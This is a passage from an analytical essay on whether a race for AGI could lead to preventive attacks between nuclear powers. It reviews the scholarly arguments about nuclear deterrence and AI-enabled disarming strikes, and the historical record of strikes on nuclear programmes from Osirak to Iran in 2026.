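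Katzke and Futerman think states can avoid the trap. Since racing risks war and a loss of control over AI, each state should prefer that neither raced, and should race only if it expects the other to. In their illustrative payoffs, a state whose rival holds back gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing, while a state whose rival races gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. The states therefore need to trust each other, and inspections could help. Root also finds conditions under which states might cooperate once the game includes accumulating risks such as misuse and proliferation.

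### Why reassurance and time may both run short

Patell and Guest use "trampling" for the worst thing a foreign government might fear, that the United States would use a decisive advantage to undermine its country's survival. They warn that a government with this fear could see the risk of nuclear war as "a price worth paying".

Such a government would be very hard to reassure. A peaceful state can normally prove its intentions by making a sacrifice that an aggressive state would refuse to make. But if the prize is lasting dominance, an aggressive state would gladly make the same sacrifice, behave well for as long as necessary and attack once it was strong enough. Good American behaviour today would therefore prove little. No American official has ever held that much power, and Patell and Guest think a rival may assume by default that officials would abuse it. Modest reassurance is likely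 to work only on a government that still doubts the threat.

In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Brundage worries more about how little time states would have. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on nuclear doctrine, diplomacy and contacts between armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state might attack because it expected a rival's AI to make its defences obsolete, enable an overwhelming offensive or open a massive gap in economic growth. If it thought it was running out of time, it might act on incomplete information. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people, which would leave governments very little time to prepare.

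Fearon answers that engineering, production and training take time, however quickly AI comes up with ideas. This is convincing for submarines and missile defences, but less so for cyberweapons. They need no factories, so Brundage's timescale of weeks or months is most plausible for them.

A state that is ahead could also attack out of fear. Mueller notes that a government might try to protect its AI programme by striking at an enemy's ability to harm the programme, before the enemy could use that ability or even finish developing it. Both governments could then believe they were only defending themselves, and he warns that such attacks could lead to a major war.

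### Improbable but still worrying

Rendall and colleagues come closest to agreeing with the sceptics. They doubt that policymakers will take superintelligence seriously or that an attack would work, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". A training run kills nobody and looks much like ordinary business, so a government would find it difficult to justify a war over one to the public.

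Rendall and colleagues point out that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and that in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war to get Soviet nuclear missiles removed from Cuba. They think leaders might take a similar risk over AI. The crisis also partly supports the sceptics, since President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike and the two governments reached a settlement. Unlike the missiles, a data centre is also not plainly a weapon.

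Rendall and colleagues take little comfort from arguments that nuclear arsenals could survive a superintelligence. They suggest that people who speculate about this might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including the prediction that a superintelligence would succeed. But the technology could be dangerous even if leaders are wrong about what it can do, because even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

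They also think deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually, and that governments have become complacent because there has been no nuclear war so far. A hypothetical constant risk of one percent a year would add up to about 40 percent over fifty years. An AI race might be dangerous for only a few years, though, and over five years the same annual risk would come to about 5 percent. Whether that is low depends on the stakes, which here are a war between nuclear powers.

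### What these authors actually predict

Hendrycks and his co-authors mainly predict sabotage, or restraint caused by the threat of sabotage. Delaney considers cyberattacks much more likely than missile strikes, and nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure less likely still. If they are right, a long and nasty campaign of sabotage could happen without a war.

Katzke and Futerman worry more about a limited strike that the attacker hopes to contain but that grows into a great-power war. Mueller considers attacks of every size and thinks the largest wars are the easiest to deter. In their later paper, Frelinger and Mueller still see serious risks to the United States in an all-out race if states expect that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead.

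The remaining authors write about war itself, with different degrees of alarm. Brundage thinks some kind of AI crisis is likely and lists preventive war as one possibility, along with accidental war between automated systems, catastrophic attacks by terrorists or states, and loss of control over AI. Patell and Guest look for ways to reduce the risk but do not estimate it. Rendall and colleagues, despite their doubts, count war among the three great dangers of a race, along with defeat by a rival and the loss of human control. They could agree with Burdette and Demelash that the probability is low and still think it much too high.

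A state that is behind and believes the first mover will gain a huge advantage can respond by racing harder rather than attacking. According to the Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, each government would be tempted to release an unfinished and unsafe AGI to stop its rival from deploying one first. Racing harder makes war less likely, but it could be just as dangerous.

### Where the two sides disagree

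- Fearon thinks a well-prepared nuclear state would remain safe from conquest, and so has less reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think such a state could still lose its deterrent, and might gamble on a limited attack to prevent that.
- States have often attacked weapons programmes, but it is unclear how much those cases reveal about an attack on a great power that already has nuclear weapons.
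- Rendall and colleagues cite past preventive wars by states that feared a rival's decisive advantage. What matters for a forecast is how often such fears ended in war and how often they passed.
- The sceptics expect AI to spread gradually, giving rivals time to respond. Brundage and others fear that a small lead could become decisive within months.
- If there is no clear threshold, a worried state may keep putting off an attack. Supporters of MAIM reply that a vague threat can still deter, and that a state can reveal its limits by starting with small attacks.
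- Not knowing what AGI will do could make leaders cautious, or it could make them assume the worst.
- Trade makes war expensive, but a government that expects to lose its independence may not care much about the expense.
- Sabotage and theft might satisfy a frightened state and so replace war. They might also fail, or provoke retaliation that leads to one.

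## Do nuclear weapons rule out an attack between AI powers?

Nuclear weapons could both deter a preventive attack and weaken the motive for it. These effects depend on different arsenals, though writers often conflate them. If China were considering bombing American data centres, American missiles could deter it, and its own missiles could weaken its motive by making it confident that it could tolerate an American AGI.

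The claims also depend on different forecasts. The United States already has the missiles that would deter a Chinese attack on an unfinished project, so that deterrence hardly depends on what AGI will be able to do. But AGI's capabilities matter enormously for whether China's missiles would keep China safe once the project is finished. They would also matter if the United States got AGI first and considered attacking China to preserve its monopoly, because China's missiles would then have to deter a country with AGI.

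Fearon makes the fullest case that nuclear weapons would rule out an attack in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. The strategist Thomas Schelling described this revolution in the 1960s, when he observed that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that to undo this, AGI would have to give its owner either a way to destroy a rival's arsenal before the rival could use it or a nearly perfect defence. He thinks both are unlikely, and he means the argument to cover superintelligence too.

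Fearon objects to giving AGI whatever abilities an argument requires. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If AGI might be able to do anything, no policy could protect anyone from it, and racing to build it would be foolish because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Fearon therefore suggests some limits. AGI cannot break the laws of physics, know which way a general will attack if the general decides by a private coin toss, or predict exactly how a complicated, one-off event will turn out when most of the relevant information is unavailable.

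### Destroying every weapon at once

To carry out a disarming first strike, an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, lorries carrying missiles, bombers that might already be in the air and any warheads in hidden stores, all at nearly the same moment. That takes thousands of steps, any of which could go wrong, and nobody can rehearse them against the real enemy. AGI might draw up a better plan than any human staff could, but Fearon doesn't see how it could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success.

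Some invented figures show why the estimate matters. Suppose the enemy has 100 weapons that could retaliate, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If the chance for each weapon is 99.9 percent, the chance of destroying them all is about 90 percent. By the formula for a first strike given earlier, the prize has to be worth about 1.7 times the damage from failure if the chance for each weapon is 99 percent, but only about a tenth of that damage if it is 99.9 percent. A difference of less than one percentage point, in a number the attacker cannot test, can therefore decide whether a strike seems worthwhile. In reality the chances would not be independent, since one wrong assumption about submarines could let the whole fleet survive.

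Submarines are the hardest targets. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Radar hardly works in seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The sea is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes run into each other. AI might detect faint signs of a submarine by combining sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images of wakes. But the attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads.

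AI seems better suited to hunting missile launchers on land. Armies parade them in public, so there are plenty of photographs for training an image-recognition system. Winter-Levy thinks AI could greatly shrink the area that an attacker would have to search and bomb. But the launchers can move, and Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker who spots one still has to send its position to a weapon and wait for the weapon to arrive. The launcher may have left by then. The defender can also hang nets over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster, all without advanced AI.

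Hackers might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. Fearon answers that states can air-gap the systems that control nuclear weapons, keeping them physically separate from outside networks, and use printed tables of random codes for messages that have to go by radio. Cutting communications would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would also have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. Even if communications stayed cut, some forces might still retaliate. British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

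Winter-Levy still considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. But an attacker could not test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war. It might also worry about malware in its own systems. Fearon suggests that if both sides had this worry, it could slightly favor peace, because neither could trust a complex operation to work.

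He has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash the people who control the weapons, but if it could, he is "not sure nuclear is even a top-five problem".

### Why more data may not be enough

Hopes of finding every weapon usually rest on sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher on whom Fearon draws heavily, argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that nobody can count on computers to remove wartime uncertainty this way. Lin (2025) reviews the book in *More Data Is Not the Answer* and explains why. Some of the data will be wrong because a sensor is faulty or an enemy has planted false information. To decide what to ignore, an analyst needs a theory of which sources are reliable, and more data of the same doubtful quality cannot supply one. The computer also has to reconcile each new reading with all the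 others. This work can grow faster than anyone can add computing power, so the calculation could take far too long to help someone plan an attack.

Lin admires the book but points out that its argument from computer science applies to the worst case, and that the cases that arise in practice may be much easier. An approximate answer may also need far less computing than a perfect one. This is a good objection if an army only wants to know roughly where the enemy's tanks are. It is weaker for a disarming strike, because an attacker that located 95 percent of a rival's missiles could still lose its cities to the other 5 percent. The rival would also try to make its missiles as hard to find as possible.

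The side hiding its forces can use AI too. According to Lin, Geist thinks AI would help that side most, because it knows its own forces and can test its deceptions on them, while the attacker has to guess. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, had already concluded that technologies of misdirection were winning. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the fear of Hendrycks and his co-authors that superintelligence could enable disarming strikes. The record so far favours Geist. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth", but that period has ended and armies can still hide.

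### A perfect shield

An attacker that could not destroy a rival's missiles might hope to shoot them down. Missiles travel between the United States and Russia or China in about half an hour, at roughly 20 times the speed of sound. Decoys are usually much cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but definitely could not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

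Fearon argues that even if a missile shield were perfect, a state could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. It could send underwater drones into harbours, or smuggle small bombs into enemy cities in advance, perhaps along routes that already carry drugs. Russia seems to be developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because of American missile defences. Andrew Lim, Fearon's occasional co-author, suggests that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep them in Lake Baikal.

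These alternatives would preserve the threat of retaliation, but some are alarming. A bomb in a foreign city is hard to guard, and if the host country found it, the discovery might start the war the bomb was meant to deter.

### What a nuclear state would still have to fear

Fearon uses North Korea as evidence that a weak nuclear state can be safe. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, and the United States has thousands more nuclear warheads. Before nuclear weapons, a country this weak would have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and the ruling Kim family has kept them despite American superiority.

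North Korea is a good example but not a conclusive one. Nobody invaded it in the more than fifty years between the end of the Korean War and its first nuclear test in 2006. Chinese protection and its ability to bombard Seoul were probably major reasons. Still, the gap in wealth and technology between North Korea and the United States is enormous, perhaps comparable to the gap that some people expect AGI to open between great powers, and it has not made North Korea obedient.

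In Fearon's view, states with nuclear weapons still have conflicts, but the weapons change what decides them. Between states without them, the stronger side can win an intense conflict even if it cares less about the outcome. Conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. Suppose that nuclear war counts as a loss of 100. A state that would lose 50 by giving way should be willing to run a risk of up to 50 percent, while a rival that would lose only 20 should stop at 20 percent, even if it has stronger conventional forces.

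Nuclear threats help a country that has fallen behind in AI. If American leaders used AGI to threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, China would have far more at stake than the United States and could make nuclear threats that Washington would struggle to match. It would therefore have less need to attack beforehand. But China could also make such threats early, using the risk of war to demand that the United States stop building AGI. Neither government would know how much risk the other would accept, and both would have reason to exaggerate how much they would accept themselves, so they could escalate too far.

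Even a surviving arsenal would not protect everything a country cares about. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake to risk a nuclear exchange. A country with AGI might win one proxy war after another. They think that if the United States lost the race, it would lose the ability to police the world but could still defend its own territory.

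For China, the equivalent loss might include Taiwan. So a nuclear state that is behind has less to fear from a rival's AGI than a state without nuclear weapons, but it may still fear losing something it regards as vital.

### If leaders stop trusting their arsenals

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike feasible. The version on the Foundation for American Innovation's website forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. Pimpale's longer piece *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists what the leader might then buy: satellites for constant surveillance, missile defences in space and more accurate weapons. These rely on known technologies that currently cost too much or take too long to deploy. Only the United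 States and China could plausibly try it, and a rival with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough.

This is a better challenge to Fearon than the idea of godlike machines, because it needs no new physics, only cheap mass production. Pimpale's date could even be too late, since AI coding agents already play what Rendall and colleagues describe as a crucial role in AI engineering. However, the attack would still have to work the first time, and many countermeasures are cheap even without AI. Huge fleets of satellites and interceptors would also be hard to hide while they were being launched, so a rival would have time to respond, possibly by attacking before the system was ready. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic, arguing that a state without a comparable AI base will eventually lose its power and that nuclear weapons can only delay this.

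From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The United States still did not attack, which is somewhat reassuring. But according to Winter-Levy, its advantage never came close to what a disarming strike would have required, so nobody knows what American leaders would have done with a larger one.

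Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government might wrongly believe that it could disarm its rival. Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and asks whether the president would accept this without question. Most presidents would presumably have doubts. But Horowitz cites his research with Lauren Kahn, which found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI tended to trust it too much, and few heads of government are AI experts.

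The belief that a rival is about to strike is more dangerous. According to the theory of the nuclear revolution, as summarised in *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021), nuclear war can begin only as a self-fulfilling prophecy, when one side becomes convinced that the other will attack very soon. Brundage's warning that a state might feel it had to strike first is a version of this. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely, but he accepts that in a crisis two frightened governments might each worry that the other would go first.

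Outside a crisis, a government that doubts its arsenal has much less dangerous options than attacking a nuclear power, such as building more missiles and hiding them better. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball 2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in their deterrents. This suggests that worried states arm before they attack, but also that they feel less safe than Fearon thinks they should. *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023) reviews four books that challenge the theory of the nuclear revolution by explaining why nuclear-armed states have kept competing so hard.

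Some ways of restoring a deterrent would make a preventive strike less attractive but an accidental nuclear war more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a government worried about assassination by drone might give more people the authority to launch. Other governments might build "dead hand" systems, which fire automatically unless someone cancels the launch at regular intervals.

Horowitz found in spring 2026 that there was still no good evidence on how AI affects nuclear stability, because armed forces had barely begun to add modern AI to their nuclear systems. He expects states that trust their second-strike capability to be cautious about adding it, and vulnerable states such as North Korea or Pakistan to be more tempted. The risk is greatest early on, when enthusiasm for a technology exceeds its reliability.

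Horowitz's article is about AI for particular tasks, not AGI, and he warns that arsenals would be in more danger if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assumed. AI has advanced very fast. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher expected it to be about 45 years before an algorithm could do mathematical research, and AI has already beaten that forecast. But hunting submarines also takes better batteries, sensors and communications, which may not improve as quickly.

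### Attacks too small for a nuclear reply

Fearon's argument is mainly about invasion and disarming strikes. Katzke and Futerman think China might expect a much smaller attack to escape nuclear retaliation, and two clashes in 2025 give some idea of whether it could.

In May 2025, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, fought for four days after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and fired missiles at what it said were militant camps in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two sides then attacked each other with drones and missiles, and India hit several Pakistani air bases before they agreed to a ceasefire. A nuclear arsenal therefore doesn't protect a country from every open missile strike on its soil. But India said it was punishing terrorists, and it wasn't trying to stop Pakistan from becoming more powerful.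 Even this limited exchange was hard to contain, since the strikes spread from alleged militant camps to air bases within days.

On 1 June, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled deep into Russia in lorries, destroying or damaging bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's doctrine allows a nuclear response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces, but Russia responded only with conventional weapons. However, the raid left its submarines and land-based missiles intact, so it could still retaliate against anyone. The two countries had also been at war for more than three years, whereas a Chinese strike on an American data centre in peacetime would be a much greater shock.

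Fearon mentions the Ukrainian raid, which used drones carried by lorry, as an example of smuggling weapons past a great power's defences. The raid supports his view that no defence can be complete, but it also weakens the case for feeling safe, because lorries could carry drones to a data centre in the same way.

Neither clash involved an attack on something a nuclear power considered the key to its future. Delaney warns that AI facilities are so important to economic and military power that a strike on them could seem more aggressive than the attacker intended. Delaney also thinks attacks on American soil would look less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. The most extreme and least likely option on Delaney's list is to explode nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse would wreck power grids and data centres and set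 AI back by years. The explosions themselves might kill almost nobody, but an American president would still have to decide how to respond to a nuclear attack.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed sites in Cuba where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. The missiles could reach much of the United States and would have partly offset a large American lead in long-range weapons. President Kennedy blockaded the island, demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles and prepared to invade. It did so after the United States promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy's adviser Theodore Sorensen later recalled that the president had put the odds of war between one in three and even.

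The shift in power that Kennedy resisted was much smaller than the one people expect from AGI. During the crisis his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues that the missiles made little difference to the military balance. Kennedy risked nuclear war anyway, partly because he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba. This seriously weakens the claim that leaders will accept a high risk of nuclear war only when their country's survival is at stake.

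But the crisis also supports some of Fearon's argument. Kennedy decided against an air strike partly because the air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and anyone planning a disarming strike today would face the same doubt. Both sides escalated and then settled, through luck as well as care. Soviet forces shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, and a Soviet submarine captain reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo.

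Threats of nuclear retaliation can create crises. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later* argues that there would probably have been no crisis over Berlin in the late 1950s and early 1960s without nuclear weapons, because only nuclear threats let the West promise to defend an enclave deep inside enemy territory. If the United States or China promised a nuclear response to any attack on its data centres, the promise might prevent some attacks, but every smaller incident would then test whether the country meant it.

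### What nuclear deterrence covers

Nuclear weapons protect strongly against invasion and against any open attack large enough to threaten a country's survival. They protect less well against a small missile strike on a data centre. The attacker could not be sure how far such a strike would escalate, but India took a similar risk when it struck Pakistan in 2025. Nuclear weapons do almost nothing to prevent covert sabotage. They also do not prevent crises in which each government expects the other to back down, and they make those crises far more dangerous.

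This assessment would change with new technical or military evidence:

- The clearest warning would be a navy that could follow all of a rival's missile submarines continuously. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) describes a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 navies would then have technology that nobody had expected until the end of the century, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment.
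- Large fleets of cheap surveillance satellites and space-based interceptors would make Pimpale's scenario more credible, especially if only one country could afford them.
- If a government found a rival's malware inside its nuclear command system, it would have reason to doubt that air-gapping works.
- Governments might reveal their own doubts by putting more weapons on high alert, giving more officers the authority to launch or moving submarines into guarded home waters.
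- If one nuclear power bombed another's AI facilities and the conflict went no further, other leaders would probably conclude that they could do the same.
- Exercises in which dummy launchers and jamming repeatedly fooled the best AI systems would strengthen the case made by Fearon and Geist. They would do more to prevent an attack if rivals heard about the results.

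## What does the record of preventive strikes show?

Governments have often feared a rival's nuclear programme, but sceptics argue that they have attacked one only when the target was weak and had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China are both strong and nuclear-armed, so on this view neither should expect the other to bomb its AI projects.

The record supports the part of this claim about nuclear weapons, since no state has openly attacked a nuclear power in peacetime to stop it from growing stronger. The part about weakness has been less convincing since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran, which had a large missile arsenal and used it to retaliate.

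### Strikes made and strikes rejected

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen attacks on the nuclear facilities of states without nuclear weapons between 1941 and the early 2010s. Most of these attacks came during wars that had other causes. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States hit Iraqi sites in the Gulf War of 1991. The cases in the table below are more relevant because stopping a weapons programme was a main reason for the attack. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations.

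| Strike | Attacker | Target's means of retaliation | Result | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, June 1981 | Israel | No nuclear weapons; army busy fighting Iran | Destroyed the Osirak reactor and killed 11 people | No war with Israel; Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Syria, September 2007 | Israel | No nuclear weapons; some missiles | Wrecked a reactor at al-Kibar before it began operating | Syria bulldozed the site and did not strike back |
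| Iran, June 2025 | Israel, then the United States | No nuclear weapons; many missiles and drones | Damaged three main nuclear sites; fate of the enriched uranium unclear | Twelve days of war; Iran kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | United States and Israel | As in 2025, plus the ability to close the Strait of Hormuz | IAEA assessment little changed after three months | Iranian attacks across the Gulf; a memorandum in June; new American strikes in November |

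Governments have also planned strikes and then dropped them. In each of the next four cases, the target kept or later acquired nuclear weapons.

| Strike considered | Target's means of retaliation | Why it did not happen | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States on China, 1963–64 | Huge army; no nuclear weapons yet | High military cost; President Johnson found the threat tolerable | China tested a bomb in October 1964 |
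| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | Huge army and a small nuclear arsenal | Risk of a long war and perhaps a nuclear reply; American disapproval | Border talks |
| India on Pakistan, 1980s | Aircraft that could hit Indian nuclear plants | Fear of retaliation and international condemnation | A 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites; both tested weapons in 1998 |
| United States on North Korea, 1994 | Artillery within range of Seoul; perhaps enough plutonium for a bomb or two | Expected cost of a war; a diplomatic deal | North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

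Only China in 1969 clearly had a nuclear arsenal, so fear of a costly conventional war was sometimes enough to restrain an attacker. It did not restrain the United States and Israel in 2026, although Iran had fired missiles at Israel the year before. The ability to retaliate evidently makes an attack on a target less likely but does not rule it out.

Some of the rejected strikes came much closer to happening than others. Fuhrmann reports that Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, approved plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and that India called off the raid at the last minute. He thinks the raid would possibly, perhaps even probably, have led to war. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later wrote of North Korea's nuclear programme that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". By contrast, historians still argue over whether the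 Soviet threats against China in 1969 were a real plan or a bluff to bring it to the negotiating table.

Would-be attackers often looked for a partner and gave up when they found none. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s, but the United States did not agree. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona after the 1981 raid on Iraq, but neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union was interested. Such refusals would be less of an obstacle to the United States or China, which could attack alone.

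The nearest thing to an exception is Iraq's 1991 attack on Israel's Dimona reactor. Iraq fired Scud missiles at the reactor, although Israel already had nuclear weapons, and missed. But Iraq was by then losing a war against an American-led coalition that was bombing it heavily.

### What made an attack more likely

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, assembled a dataset of every known case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found this was more likely when the two states had a past violent conflict, when the target's government was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. Neither the prospect of military retaliation nor worry about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers.

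The dataset covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so its result on retaliation, which seems to count against the sceptics, cannot show whether a nuclear arsenal deters an attack. The dataset also includes plans that leaders dropped, and Fuhrmann's case histories give fear of retaliation or condemnation as a reason in several of these cases. Such fears may strongly discourage governments from carrying out an attack even if they do little to discourage planning one.

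In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code behind the finding about past conflict in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. They got the same coefficient, 2.845, with a standard error of about 1.006, according to FORRT's catalogue of replication studies. That gives a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 4.8. Past conflict therefore very probably raises the risk, but there are too few cases to tell by how much.

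The three conditions are not reassuring when applied to AI. China has an autocratic government, its interests differ sharply from America's, and the two countries fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Every non-nuclear state that Fuhrmann lists as the victim of an attack was a non-democracy. If the same pattern held between nuclear powers, a Chinese AI project would be a more likely target than an American one. If the United States had a monopoly on AGI, this would fit Burdette and Demelash's suspicion that the state with the monopoly is the more likely attacker.

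Iran later became a test of the theory. In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that an attack on Iran was less likely than news reports implied. Neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran, whereas the only two peacetime strikes until then, on Iraq and Syria, had followed several wars between the attacker and the target. Iran had also spread its programme over many sites, some possibly secret, so bombing was unlikely to work.

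The forecast held for 13 years before it failed. The theory can partly explain the failure, because Israel and Iran attacked each other directly in 2024, which gave them the history of open conflict they had lacked. But the practical obstacles to a strike remained, since Iran's programme was still dispersed and partly under a mountain. The sceptics expect similar doubts about success to protect AI projects. In Iran's case, those doubts delayed an attack for a long time but did not stop two governments from eventually carrying one out.

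### How much depends on the leader

The political scientist Rachel Whitlark thinks researchers have paid too little attention to individual leaders. She mainly compares two American presidents who faced the same Chinese nuclear programme, a comparison Volpe (2018) examines in detail in *Article Review 91*. John F. Kennedy had long feared that the spread of nuclear weapons would lead to catastrophe, and he did not believe the United States could deter a nuclear-armed Mao Zedong. He had his officials study military options, which according to Fuhrmann included using Taiwanese saboteurs and tactical nuclear weapons. Lyndon Johnson was less worried about both dangers and decided not to act even when a Chinese test was imminent.

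Whitlark argues that leaders will leave force out of consideration only if they believe both that the spread of nuclear weapons is generally manageable and that the particular rival can be deterred once it has them. A leader who lacks either belief will at least ask for military plans.

Volpe admires the theory but finds the evidence on Johnson less clear-cut. Kennedy had already ordered the studies, so Johnson had no need to order them again, and he may have concluded that it was too late to stop China. After the test, a committee that Johnson appointed did consider using force. American officials have also rarely been optimistic about proliferation, so optimism is a poor explanation for why strikes are so rare. The administration of George H. W. Bush included some famous pessimists, yet its officials refused even to discuss force against North Korea for fear of upsetting their diplomacy.

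In 2007 Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian nuclear reactor. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily but expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack on a sovereign country, so he declined and Israel bombed it instead. The two leaders may have held different beliefs, but a Syrian nuclear weapon would also have been a much greater danger to Israel than to the United States. Whitlark has since extended her argument to Israel and, according to Georgia Tech, finds that its prime ministers have wide latitude over preventive force.

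If she is even partly right, the risk of an attack over AGI could change quickly with an American election or a new leader in Beijing.

### Did the strikes work?

Scholars still disagree about whether Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it did, partly because the reactor was badly suited to producing plutonium. If so, the reactor was not much of a threat.

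Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no covert weapons programme before the raid. The raid prompted it to start one, but also forced it to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Despite much wasted effort, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons ten years later. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* adds that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money. It describes the raid as a "preventive war paradox", the political scientist Scott Silverstone's term for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

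Defenders of the raid on Iraq's reactor point out that neither Iraq nor Syria ever got a bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that later events set both programmes back for much longer than the technical damage alone would have done. One of those events was the 1991 Gulf War, which Saddam brought on by invading Kuwait before he had a bomb. The raid had given Israel time, but it did not cause that war. It did cause other delays, because France, which had supplied the reactor, refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards.

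Braut-Hegghammer's conclusion is the most convincing one, that the raid on Osirak made a bomb harder to build but made Saddam want it more. If he had not invaded Kuwait, people might now remember the raid as a disaster.

Iran had learned from Iraq's experience and spread out its facilities, so the attacks on it have been much larger. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations, Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Scientific American reports that before the attacks Iran had 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

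Iran then kept inspectors away from its enrichment sites. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) reports that the IAEA's board passed another resolution in November 2025, and that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of February 2026 but didn't destroy all the uranium. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* reports that the United States hit tunnel entrances to block access to the uranium, and that in March the IAEA believed a little over 200 kilograms lay underground at Esfahan.

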